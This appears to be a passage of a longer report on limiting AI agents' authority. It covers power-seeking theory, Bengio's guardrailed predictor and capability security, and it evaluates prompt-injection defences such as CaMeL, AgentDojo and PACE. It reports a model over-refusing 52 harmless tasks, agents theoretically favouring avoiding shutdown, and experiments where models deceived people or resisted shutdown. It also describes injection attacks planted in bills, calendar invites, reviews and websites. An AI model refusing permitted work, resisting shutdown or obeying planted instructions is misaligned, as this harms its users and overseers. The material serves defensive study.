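In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources and time, rather than one agent with wide-ranging goals. A translation service can surpass every human translator without having wider goals. Some services could help develop others, so AI could improve without a single agent rewriting itself.

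Drexler's AI services may act within their tasks as well as give advice. For the shop, one service might search the logs, another write a repair, another test it on a copy of the site and another install it. None would do the whole job or have all the access it requires. As *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* notes, Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents. He writes that "their importance is assumed, not debated."

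The difficulty is joining the services. If the engineer passes each result to the next service, the delay returns, and if software does it, the combination is itself an agent, even if the individual services don't look like agents. It may still be safer than one program with every password, because the service that installs repairs can reject a repair that has not passed its tests. But the shop has to know beforehand which services it needs. If the cause turns out to be an expired certificate at the company that handles its card payments, and no service covers that, a person has to take over.

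### Why most goals favour keeping options open

One argument for advice-only AI is that agents might seek power nobody meant to give them. Money, access and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may try to get them whatever its goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists this argument among the reasons to avoid building goal-directed AI. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

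Their theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Each action leads to possible next states with fixed probabilities, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward over time.

Suppose an agent can go left to state A and stay there for good, or go right to a junction and choose between B and C, where it also stays. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states. In four of them, the highest reward is at B or C, so going right is optimal. If A stands for being switched off and there are 99 other final states, staying on is optimal in 99% of the arrangements.

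Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V(s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the possible reward functions. If each reward in the example is a random number between 0 and 1, the power is 2/3 at the junction, the average of the higher of two such numbers, and 1/2 at A.

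The general theorem has a strict condition. Some relabelling of the states must turn the set of futures open after one action into part of the set open after the other. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more options as favour the other. The result about shutdown also holds only if the agent cares about its average reward over the very long run.

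This doesn't show that trained agents seek power. "Most" refers to ways of shuffling rewards between states, and developers don't choose rewards that way. A shop could reward its agent for repairing the checkout and then switching itself off, and an optimal agent would do so. Training also seldom produces an optimal policy, and the resulting system may not pursue the reward its developers used. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many decision-making rules that aren't optimal, but it still doesn't show which goals training produces. Evidence about that has to come from trained systems. Bengio and colleagues cite a growing number of experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down.

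The argument also implies that, whatever an agent wants, the broad access that makes it useful would also be useful to a thief. For example, an engineer would be tempted to give the agent an administrator's password because it helps with repairing almost any fault in the shop.

A related claim is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent achieves more. Part of this follows from how the sets are defined. If S is the set of safe plans and P the set of all plans, the best plan in P is at least as good as the best in S, because P contains S. An unsafe plan is strictly better only if breaking a safety rule helps. An agent that installs repairs without testing them would get the checkout working sooner on most nights. If the shop judges agents only by minutes of downtime, this agent will score better than a careful one until something goes badly wrong,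 but the careful agent may score better if the shop also counts lost orders and corrupted records over a whole year. The claim doesn't show how large the gap is, and a small gap may be acceptable in exchange for safety.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, wants to build an adviser whose training gives it no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as "Scientist AI", and the paper on the disinterested predictor describes the design's parts in more detail.

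The process starts with "contextualization", which rewrites the training text to separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The training data record that the company made the statement but leave open whether the product is safe. Contextualization is meant to stop the AI from adopting the aims of the people whose words it reads.

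The Predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true given all the data. An Explainer proposes possible reasons, such as "the new version rejects foreign cards", and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and uses them to refine its answer. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. The Predictor can forecast that its own advice will cause a panic, but its training doesn't push it toward causing or avoiding one.

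Any acting takes place in the Scaffold, ordinary code that people can inspect. The Scaffold includes a Guardrail, which asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H is if the system releases an answer and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The Guardrail blocks the answer when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), and α is a threshold that people set. The same test can apply to an agent's proposed action. If a command would raise the chance of losing customer records from 1% to 3%, the difference is about 1.12, so a threshold of 1 would block it.

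This rule works if doing nothing is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other cases need separate treatment. An outage is one of them. Suppose H is the loss of a thousand orders, which is 90% likely if nobody acts, 85% likely after a clumsy repair and 10% likely if the shop goes back to the old version. The rule would allow the clumsy repair because it makes H slightly less likely than doing nothing does.

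The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much extra risk of harm even behind the Guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained, randomly generated ones with about the same error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a Predictor that must wrongly approve 10,000 messages from a mental-health chatbot to cause such harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

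The theorem doesn't assume that the Predictor's errors are independent, and they wouldn't be if it had a hidden goal. The dispute is over whether training could favour such a Predictor, a possibility the theorem includes in C. The researchers argue that C should be small because nothing in the training signal points towards harm. This is plausible, but they say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but they couldn't prove it right.

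*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, concludes that there is no tradeoff between accuracy and safety. This conclusion applies at most to the Predictor's honesty, because the formal argument excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. An honest forecast of which servers are easiest to break into would help an attacker as much as a defender.

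LawZero had not demonstrated a working product by late 2026. Its June paper lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't give a finished method, and it leaves experimental tests to future work. An experiment on LawZero's research page examines whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal signals, which is relevant to safety but isn't a test of a Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero's roughly 40 staff were aiming first to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November, LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027.

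That first product would supervise agents such as Claude, not replace them. LawZero also hopes that Scientist AI will help researchers come up with hypotheses, and advice may be most of what they need for that. For the shop, however, LawZero's near-term plan still requires a person or another system to do the repair.

### Repairing the checkout

How much the shop loses by relying on advice varies from step to step.

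| Step | Advice alone | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for a cause | About as good | The AI needs to read records but not change them |
| Test the cause on a live server | Slower | An engineer has to run each test |
| Put the old version back | Slower, or impossible if nobody is available | Orders fail until someone acts |
| Write a repair | About as good | The repair is only text until someone installs it |
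| Test the repair on a copy of the site | Slower | Each failed attempt needs another round |
| Install it and reverse it within seconds if errors rise | Impossible | No person can react that fast |

Karnofsky's proposal works well for searching and writing, which require much of the skill. Gwern's commercial argument is strongest for running the live tests and restoring the old version. The claim that acting improves thinking applies mainly to the tests. Drexler's services could do every step if the shop has prepared for that kind of fault, and a Scientist AI could estimate the risk of each command before another system runs it.

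An ordinary program can handle the last step by watching the error rate and restoring the old version when the rate passes a limit. The program does not need to understand the fault, so the AI that diagnosed it does not need permission to restore the old version. If the shop had set a suitable limit beforehand, the program could do this at two in the morning without waking anyone. Even this narrow permission can be misused, since an attacker who could trigger the program might bring back an old version with a known security hole.

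## Can an agent be skilled without being given much power?

The program that restores the shop's old software can do only one thing, so an attacker who takes it over gains little. An agent that diagnoses faults or pays bills needs more authority, but it may not need all of its owner's. Computer scientists were developing ways to give programs narrow permissions long before language models existed. These methods limit what a program can access without making it less skilled.

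### Giving a program only what it needs

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an error or accident and leaves fewer programs to investigate if someone misuses a privilege.

They also advised designers to list what a program may do rather than what it may not do, because omissions from a list of permissions are easier to notice. If the designer forgets a permission, the program fails to do something and somebody complains, but a forgotten prohibition leaves the program able to do something it shouldn't, and an attacker may be the first to notice.

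Designers of ordinary computers have mostly ignored this advice. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs some memory and processor time, a window to draw in, the player's clicks and one file for the score. On the widely used operating systems of the day, it ran with all the player's authority, so it could delete any file the player could, or search the player's email for information to sell. The alternative was to run it as an applet, a program with so little authority that it couldn't save the score.

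This looks like Yudkowsky's choice between scissors that cut people and scissors that cut nothing. Miller rejects the choice, because the least authority that does a job is by definition enough to do it. But it is hard to find out how much authority that is, because a program's needs are often unknown before it starts and change as it runs. Solitaire needs to write to a file only once the player has picked one, so an administrator who writes a fixed list of permissions in advance has to allow every file the player might pick. Miller recommends granting authority at the moment of the request instead, and whether that works depends on how the user's choice of file reaches the program.

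### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true, set in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned customers' programs into a form the machine could run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging notes.

The staff then made the compiler record which features of the programming language people used. It saved these records in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned this file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had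 a licence for SYSX. The debugging notes replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler, which opened the file, did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it "serves two masters". It should have used the customer's authority to write the debugging notes and the company's authority to write the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use.

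An access control list, the usual way to protect a file, doesn't help. It records who may use the file. When the compiler tries to open BILL, the system checks the list and finds that the compiler may write there. The list doesn't record whose purpose the writing serves, so the system can't use it to distinguish a customer's request from the company's own.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could block output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could block every name in SYSX, but some people were entitled to write to that directory. It could block BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added one. The company added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two choices, and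 files weren't the only things that needed protection.

Least privilege alone would not have solved the problem either. Suppose the staff had let the compiler write to STAT, which it needed, but not to BILL. BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the place for debugging notes and wiped out the statistics.

### A token instead of a name

Hardy's solution is to replace file names with security capabilities, which are tokens that grant access to a file. The company gives the compiler a token for STAT, and the customer hands over another for the file that should receive the debugging notes. The compiler writes each kind of output with the token meant for it. Knowing that BILL exists no longer helps a customer who has no right to it, because that customer has no token for BILL.

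The idea of security capabilities was about a decade old when the billing records disappeared. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability systems, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a computer that many programs would share. Each computation held a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not change it.

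Miller compares two Unix commands that can both copy a file but need different amounts of access. To copy a file with cp, a user types two file names after the command. The command receives the names as text and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. When the user copies a file with cat, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) opens both files and gives cat the means to read one and write to the other, so cat needs no other access to the user's files. Unix gives both commands all the user's authority anyway. But the authority a task requires depends partly on how the user's choice reaches the program, and a better design can reduce it without making the program less useful.

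*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains how programs can share such tokens safely. To give Bob access to Carol, a program called Alice must already have access to both. An owner can therefore isolate Bob by ensuring that no program with access to share can reach him. Alice can also lend access by giving Bob a forwarder that relays his messages to Carol, then disabling it when the job is done. An agent could get access to a mailbox this way and lose it at the end of the task.

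The tokens don't guarantee good behaviour. Miller and colleagues note that a program still has to use each one for its intended purpose. A program that tries every token it holds until one works can become a confused deputy again.

### Why a hijacked agent is a confused deputy

Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes an agent built on a language model as a confused deputy "by construction". People give it instructions in ordinary language, which doesn't prove that the writer had the right to give them.

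The invoice agent that reads a hostile note in a bill closely matches Hardy's story. The sender of the bill can't move the firm's money but can write an account number, just as the customer could write a file name. The agent can move the money, and if it follows the note, it uses the firm's authority for the sender's purpose.

However, the customer could change only which file the compiler wrote to, because the compiler's code fixed everything else. An attacker may be able to change a language model's whole task. If the model holds separate tokens for reading bills, sending email and making payments, a note in a bill might cause it to use all of them for the attacker. The tokens still limit the damage to what they cover, but nobody can yet rely on a language model to use each token for the right purpose, as a programmer can make a compiler do. Some other part of the system has to decide how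 the agent uses its tokens, and outsiders' text must not be able to influence that part.

### Deciding before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit a skilled agent's power. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. Each design takes some authority away from whichever part of the agent reads the text, so the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. Each also makes some tasks harder or impossible.

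In the action-selector design, the model only matches a request to one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the password-change page. Because the agent has no authority to take unlisted actions or react to results, it can't handle unforeseen requests or tasks where one step depends on the outcome of another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that an assistant that sorts a user's files would lose most of the benefit of using a language model under this design.

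The plan-then-execute design lets the agent compose its own list of actions, but it must finish the list before it reads anything from outside. Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to a calendar and an email account to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant writes a plan with two steps:

1. calendar.read(today)
2. email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")

The blank is for the text of the email, which the assistant can't write until it has seen the calendar. Suppose an attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the calendar to a stranger. The assistant reads this only after the plan is complete. The plan contains one email to one address, so the planted text can't make the assistant send the schedule anywhere else. It can still change what the email contains. John Doe might receive a schedule with a false meeting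 in it, or a message asking him to approve something.

The user's request specified the recipient before the assistant opened the calendar, much as the shell opens both files before cat runs. The protection is weaker if the assistant has to look up the recipient. If the user had asked the assistant to send the schedule to the organiser of the three o'clock meeting, it would have had to get the address from the calendar, where a planted entry could have supplied the wrong one.

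The agent is no longer allowed to choose a new action after reading something. It can't do whatever this morning's emails ask, because the steps depend on what the emails say. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the restriction to matter little for an email and calendar assistant, since outsiders' messages should rarely determine what it does. The engineer with the broken checkout would lose much more, because the result of each test determines which test to run next.

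### Reading without acting

Other designs separate the model that reads outside text from the model that acts. In the map-reduce design, the agent starts a separate copy of the model for each document. These copies have no tools and can return only a tightly limited answer. For example, an agent might need to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. Each copy reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A second stage collects the matching files and sends the email. A malicious file can cause its copy to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect the other files or make the agent send them to an attacker. Because the copies return so little information, the design is unsuitable for work that requires comparing the documents in detail.

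The dual-LLM design, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, is more flexible. It divides the work between a privileged model, which has the tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. For instance, the privileged model might have the quarantined one find an email address in a document. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as $VAR$, and the privileged model can give the instruction to email $VAR$ without seeing the address. The software fills in the address when it sends the email.

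The model with the tools can't see the documents, so it can't do tasks that require understanding a document to decide what to do next. A document can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address.

In the code-then-execute design, the privileged model writes a complete program before anything reads outside data. For the schedule, the program might be:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
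text = quarantined_model("tidy this up", schedule)
email.write(text, "john.doe@company.com")
```

As before, this protects the address but not the text, because only the address is fixed. But a program can also contain loops and conditions, so it can handle a longer or more varied task than a simple list can. The agent has no authority to depart from the program, so it fails when something happens that the program doesn't cover.

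The context-minimization design guards against a hostile user. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply. The user's words can influence what the chatbot looks up but not how it presents the result. But the reply also can't address anything the query left out. In a medical chatbot built this way, the final explanation leaves out anything the patient mentioned that wasn't in the summary of symptoms.

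### Product reviews and source code

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten imagined applications, and the cost depends heavily on how narrow the job is.

One of the narrowest agents is a product recommender, which reads customers' reviews of toasters, for example, and summarises each one's good and bad points. If it reads all the reviews together, an attacker can use one of them to tell it to ignore its instructions and recommend a particular toaster. With map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each review and marks which of a few fixed categories apply, such as "good price" or "easy to use". An ordinary program then adds up the marks. An attacker can still get every good quality marked for their own product, but they could do that by writing a glowing review with no hidden instructions. A small drawback is that someone has to choose the categories, though the model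 can suggest some.

A programming assistant has a much broader job. It reads documentation on the web, installs software packages, and writes and submits code. Any of the documentation or packages could contain instructions to add a security hole or leak a password. The developer could approve each sensitive action, but this removes much of the reason for having the assistant, and an attacker can get around it. A hijacked assistant can write code that refers to a malicious package, leaving the developer to install it when the code won't run.

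Restricting the assistant to trusted sources is safer but makes it much less useful. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider uses a quarantined model to convert outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of the functions a package offers, with each name limited to, say, 30 characters. This conversion is likely to remove an attack, but it also removes the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on. The recommender needs only a few facts from each review, which fit in a form, while the programming assistant needs details among which an attacker can hide instructions.

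Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure an agent built for one application, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. They presented this as a belief, without proof, in June 2025. Some newer models resist standard attacks very well, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that in a large competition, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they faced. So the judgement about guarantees still looks right, although an owner might accept a small risk without a guarantee.

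### Recording where each piece of data came from

A fixed program determines an agent's steps, but outsiders can still influence the data that passes through them. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a version of the code-then-execute design that also checks that data.

As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. A quarantined model processes any outside text that the program passes to it. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin, including the other values used to produce it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy and blocks any action the policy forbids, such as emailing private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

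For the schedule, the interpreter would record that John Doe's address came from the user and that the text came from the calendar. The text keeps its label even if a model tidies it up, because the new text still depends on the old. The firm could allow private calendar data to go to an address the user typed but not to one taken from a calendar entry. If the user had asked the assistant to write to the organiser of the three o'clock meeting, the interpreter would stop before sending so that the user could check the address. This covers the case that the fixed plan missed, but it also interrupts the user when the address is genuine.

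Hardy's compiler failed because it couldn't keep its two sources of authority separate. CaMeL uses ordinary software to make a similar separation, so its safety doesn't depend on a language model correctly tracking who wrote which text.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call one part of this protection control-flow integrity, which means the agent takes only steps that appear in a plan based on trusted information. Outsiders can still affect which of those steps happen. Suppose the program forwards an email to a manager if the quarantined model judges it urgent and files it otherwise. An attacker can get an email forwarded by making it sound urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It can't add a step that the planning model didn't write, but it can do harm if one of the planned steps is dangerous.

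The labels are also imperfect. For example, a program might start by setting a variable to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions a lawsuit. If the email doesn't mention one, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the variable may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found gaps of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter. More careful tracking could close them. Labels must also be passed along when one agent delegates to another, or the second agent may treat an outsider's text as a trusted instruction.

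A more basic problem is that the agent has to plan before seeing any data. The planning model needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that reads that output. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most failures on legitimate tasks happened because the agent had committed to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another step was needed, but it was too late to add one. In other cases the agent requested a machine's records from one period, received those from another, and continued anyway. An ordinary agent could have checked the dates and requested the records again.

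### Harm within the rules

These methods limit hijacking by keeping outsiders' text away from the agent's decisions. They do much less to stop a user who misuses authority they rightfully hold. If the dishonest employee tells the invoice agent to pay a secret account, the account number comes from the user, so the plan includes it and a policy that trusts the user allows the payment. Hardy's tokens have the same limit, because an employee entitled to write to BILL could give the compiler a token for that file and destroy the records.

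The interpreter could block payments to the secret account by enforcing the firm's list of approved payees. But it couldn't use labels to detect a fake supplier on that list, because a label shows only where an account number came from.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend checking each user's identity and giving the agent no more access than its user has. This stops employees from using the agent to open colleagues' private files, but they can still abuse the access they already have. An honest user can also cause trouble by copying text from an attacker's website into a request, because the planning model then treats that text as part of the user's instructions.

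An attacker can still do harm with permissions the agent needs for its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Both seem harmless, and the assistant needs both to tidy a folder. But a malicious file could still cause it to find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. Narrower tools would help, such as a command that can move files only within the folder the user wants tidied.

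A tool can do some harm no matter how narrow it is. Miller admits that even a properly confined Solitaire could lie about the player's score. Similarly, an assistant that can only email John Doe must still be able to choose what to write, and an attacker who influences that choice can deceive Doe.

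## How much usefulness is lost when an agent's powers are restricted?

An agent that has to finish its plan before reading an email can't carry out instructions it finds in the email. How much usefulness this loses depends on how much real work requires following such instructions. Researchers estimate the loss with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the results. Benchmarks for restricted agents have to measure usefulness as well as safety, because an agent that does nothing would score well on safety.

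### How AgentDojo keeps score

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that many later studies use. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated settings, called suites, each with its own tools and data. The workspace suite has 40 tasks involving email, a calendar and shared files. The Slack suite has 21 tasks in a workplace chat program, the travel suite has 20 and the banking suite has 16. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is the invoice agent's job.

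Each suite also has a list of attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every goal in its suite and plants the attacker's instructions in text that the agent will read during the task. The banking suite has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 attacked cases. The first version of the benchmark had 629 cases in total, and later versions have 949 because the workspace suite has more goals.

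Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code computes all three by inspecting the simulated accounts and inboxes after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because planted instructions that fool the agent might also fool the judge.

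In one early test, GPT-4o chose the tools it needed for a task before reading any outside text, and then lost access to the others. The attack success rate fell to 7.5%. The restriction worked well because many tasks only require reading, while the attacks on them require sending or changing something. But in 17% of cases, the tools that the task required were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs a tool for sending money, which an attacker could use to steal.

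Those cases fit the strong thesis, at least if authority means access to whole tools. The 17% is a share of pairs, each made up of one task and one attack. It doesn't show how often the thesis holds, because a task that is safe from one attacker's goal may be vulnerable to another that nobody listed. Narrower tools, such as one that pays only approved accounts, would lower the figure.

### The cost of a binding plan

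Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same 97 tasks to measure how much usefulness agents lose under CaMeL, which makes an agent follow a program written before it sees outside data. They first divided each suite's tools among two to four specialised agents. Another agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and delegates parts of the job to them. In the banking suite, one agent makes payments, another reads files and a third manages the account's settings. Unrestricted models did about as well on this version, called MultiAgentDojo, as on the original.

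Researchers tested five models in three settings: with no added restrictions, with each agent running CaMeL separately, and with CaMeL plus a system that tracked outsiders' text as it passed between agents. Each model faced 949 attacked cases in each setting. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases with no added restrictions, 0.2% with separate restrictions and 0.0% with tracking across agents.

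The researchers also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks with no attacks. One task is to list the sensors on a cooling unit that could reveal an overheating compressor. They left out 29 of the 141 tasks because the required data didn't exist. A language model judged performance on the other 112.

Each cell below gives the percentage with no restriction, then with separate restrictions, then with restrictions across agents.

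| Model | Attack success | Utility on MultiAgentDojo | Utility on AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 | 87.5 / 82.1 / 79.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 | 88.4 / 67.0 / 67.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 | 81.2 / 64.3 / 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 | 75.9 / 55.4 / 50.9 |
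| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 | 64.3 / 20.5 / 26.8 |

The loss tends to be smaller for the strongest models. Under the full restriction on MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 lost more than two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do, while GPT-5.5 lost only about a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 20.6 percentage points, the same as GPT-5.5, but that was three quarters of the tasks Flash-Lite could otherwise do. The trend has exceptions; for example, Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on AssetOpsBench without restrictions, but lost 20.5 points when restricted, while GPT-5.5 lost 8.

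Greater skill can partly make up for less authority, because a model that better predicts what a tool might return can write a plan that covers more of the possibilities. GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models date from 2025, so their heavy losses are a poor guide to what a firm would lose with a current model. But a model can't always predict what is in a file it hasn't opened, so even a better planner will sometimes commit to the wrong plan, which was the main cause of failure here.

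The low success rate of attacks on Flash-Lite isn't evidence of good judgement either, because the model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. A model that often fails at its user's requests will probably often fail at an attacker's too. Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

The few attacks that got past separate restrictions all crossed from one agent to another. In one case, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and an attacker had planted instructions on both to send a link to someone called Alice. The orchestrator pasted the text of one site into its request to the agent that sends Slack messages. That agent trusted the orchestrator's requests, so it sent Alice the link.

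When the restrictions carried across agents, an attack on the same task failed and Dora got her feedback. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this run as completing the task, but the result was worthless to the user, because the model that wrote the plan couldn't see the websites and had made up its opinion of them in advance. It praised Dora's "clean design" and informative content, although her page, apart from the attacker's text, consisted of two short sentences, one of which gave her email address.

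The measured loss of utility also excludes any effect of CaMeL's security policies, which the researchers switched off because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Policies that make the agent stop and ask the user could lower utility further. Without security policies, a binding plan doesn't prevent the usual invoice scam, because the plan is already to pay whatever account the bill names.

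### No successful attacks, and 52 refusals

None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even with no added restriction. On these numbers alone, the full restriction prevented no successful attacks and reduced the model's completed tasks from 84 to 64.

Peters-Gill and colleagues do not treat the zero as evidence of general robustness, since it may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. The 949 cases combine only 35 attackers' goals with 97 tasks, so they are much less varied than 949 separately designed cases would be. NIST's tests showed that attacks written for a particular agent can succeed far more often. A firm that restricts GPT-5.5 gives up 20 of the 97 tasks for protection against attackers more determined than those the benchmark simulates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

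Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. They suspect that the model associates AgentDojo's settings with prompt injection and therefore becomes cautious. If so, an ordinary firm might see far fewer refusals.

The refusals also make it hard to tell how much usefulness was lost to the restriction. The count of 52 appears to include any task that Fable 5 refused in at least one setting, because it completed 67 of the 97 tasks with no restriction and could not have done so if it had refused 52 of them in that setting. Under the full restriction it completed 51. On the 45 tasks it never refused, it went from 41 to 38. If that reading is right, tasks it refused at some point account for 13 of the 16 lost completions, and refusals may explain more of the loss than the binding plan does.

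### Checking each action as it happens

A less rigid approach lets the agent choose its next step after reading outside text but checks every step before it takes effect. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to turn the user's request into permissions, such as what the agent may do and to which files or accounts. Just before each use of a tool, it compares the action with those permissions. It also traces whether outside text could have influenced the action.

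In tests on eight benchmarks with three models, PACE reduced utility on the full benchmarks by at most three percentage points. On AgentDojo, the most effective group of attacks against GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded every time without PACE and 8.11% of the time with it. Utility fell from 73.77% to 72.05%.

PACE seems to reduce an agent's usefulness much less than a binding plan does, but its formal guarantees apply only to a strict version. All the experiments used a looser version, which can let through some actions that the strict one would block. The small loss of usefulness was therefore measured on a system that lacks the full guarantee.

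In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, the loss of usefulness depended heavily on what the system checked. Without a defence, the agent completed 76.8% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks. When the system relied only on tracing outside influence, the agent completed 13.6% of those tasks and none on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Nearly everything a useful agent does depends on something it has read, so a rule against outside influence blocks most of its work. When the system checked only whether the user's request authorised the action, the agent completed 64.6% of the AgentDojo tasks. Both checks stopped all the AgentDojo attacks.

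With the complete system, utility on the AgentDyn sample fell by half, from 66.7% to 33.3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point limit on utility loss doesn't hold here.

Of 30 attacks that adapted to the defence, all run on AgentDojo tasks, 21 succeeded against the undefended agent and none against PACE. With so few trials, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. All 30 attacks aimed at something the user hadn't authorised, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who stays within the agent's permissions.

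### Two keys for a dangerous command

Firms often require one employee to propose a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. One component drafts an action, a second approves or rejects it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the records.

Jing tested the system on 117 disguised commands, such as ones that used an unusual form of a file's name to get past a filter. When the agent could run commands directly, 98.3% of these attacks succeeded. The complete system reduced this to 7.7%. Without the sandbox, an operating-system feature that limits where a program can write, the approval rules and other checks let 30.8% through.

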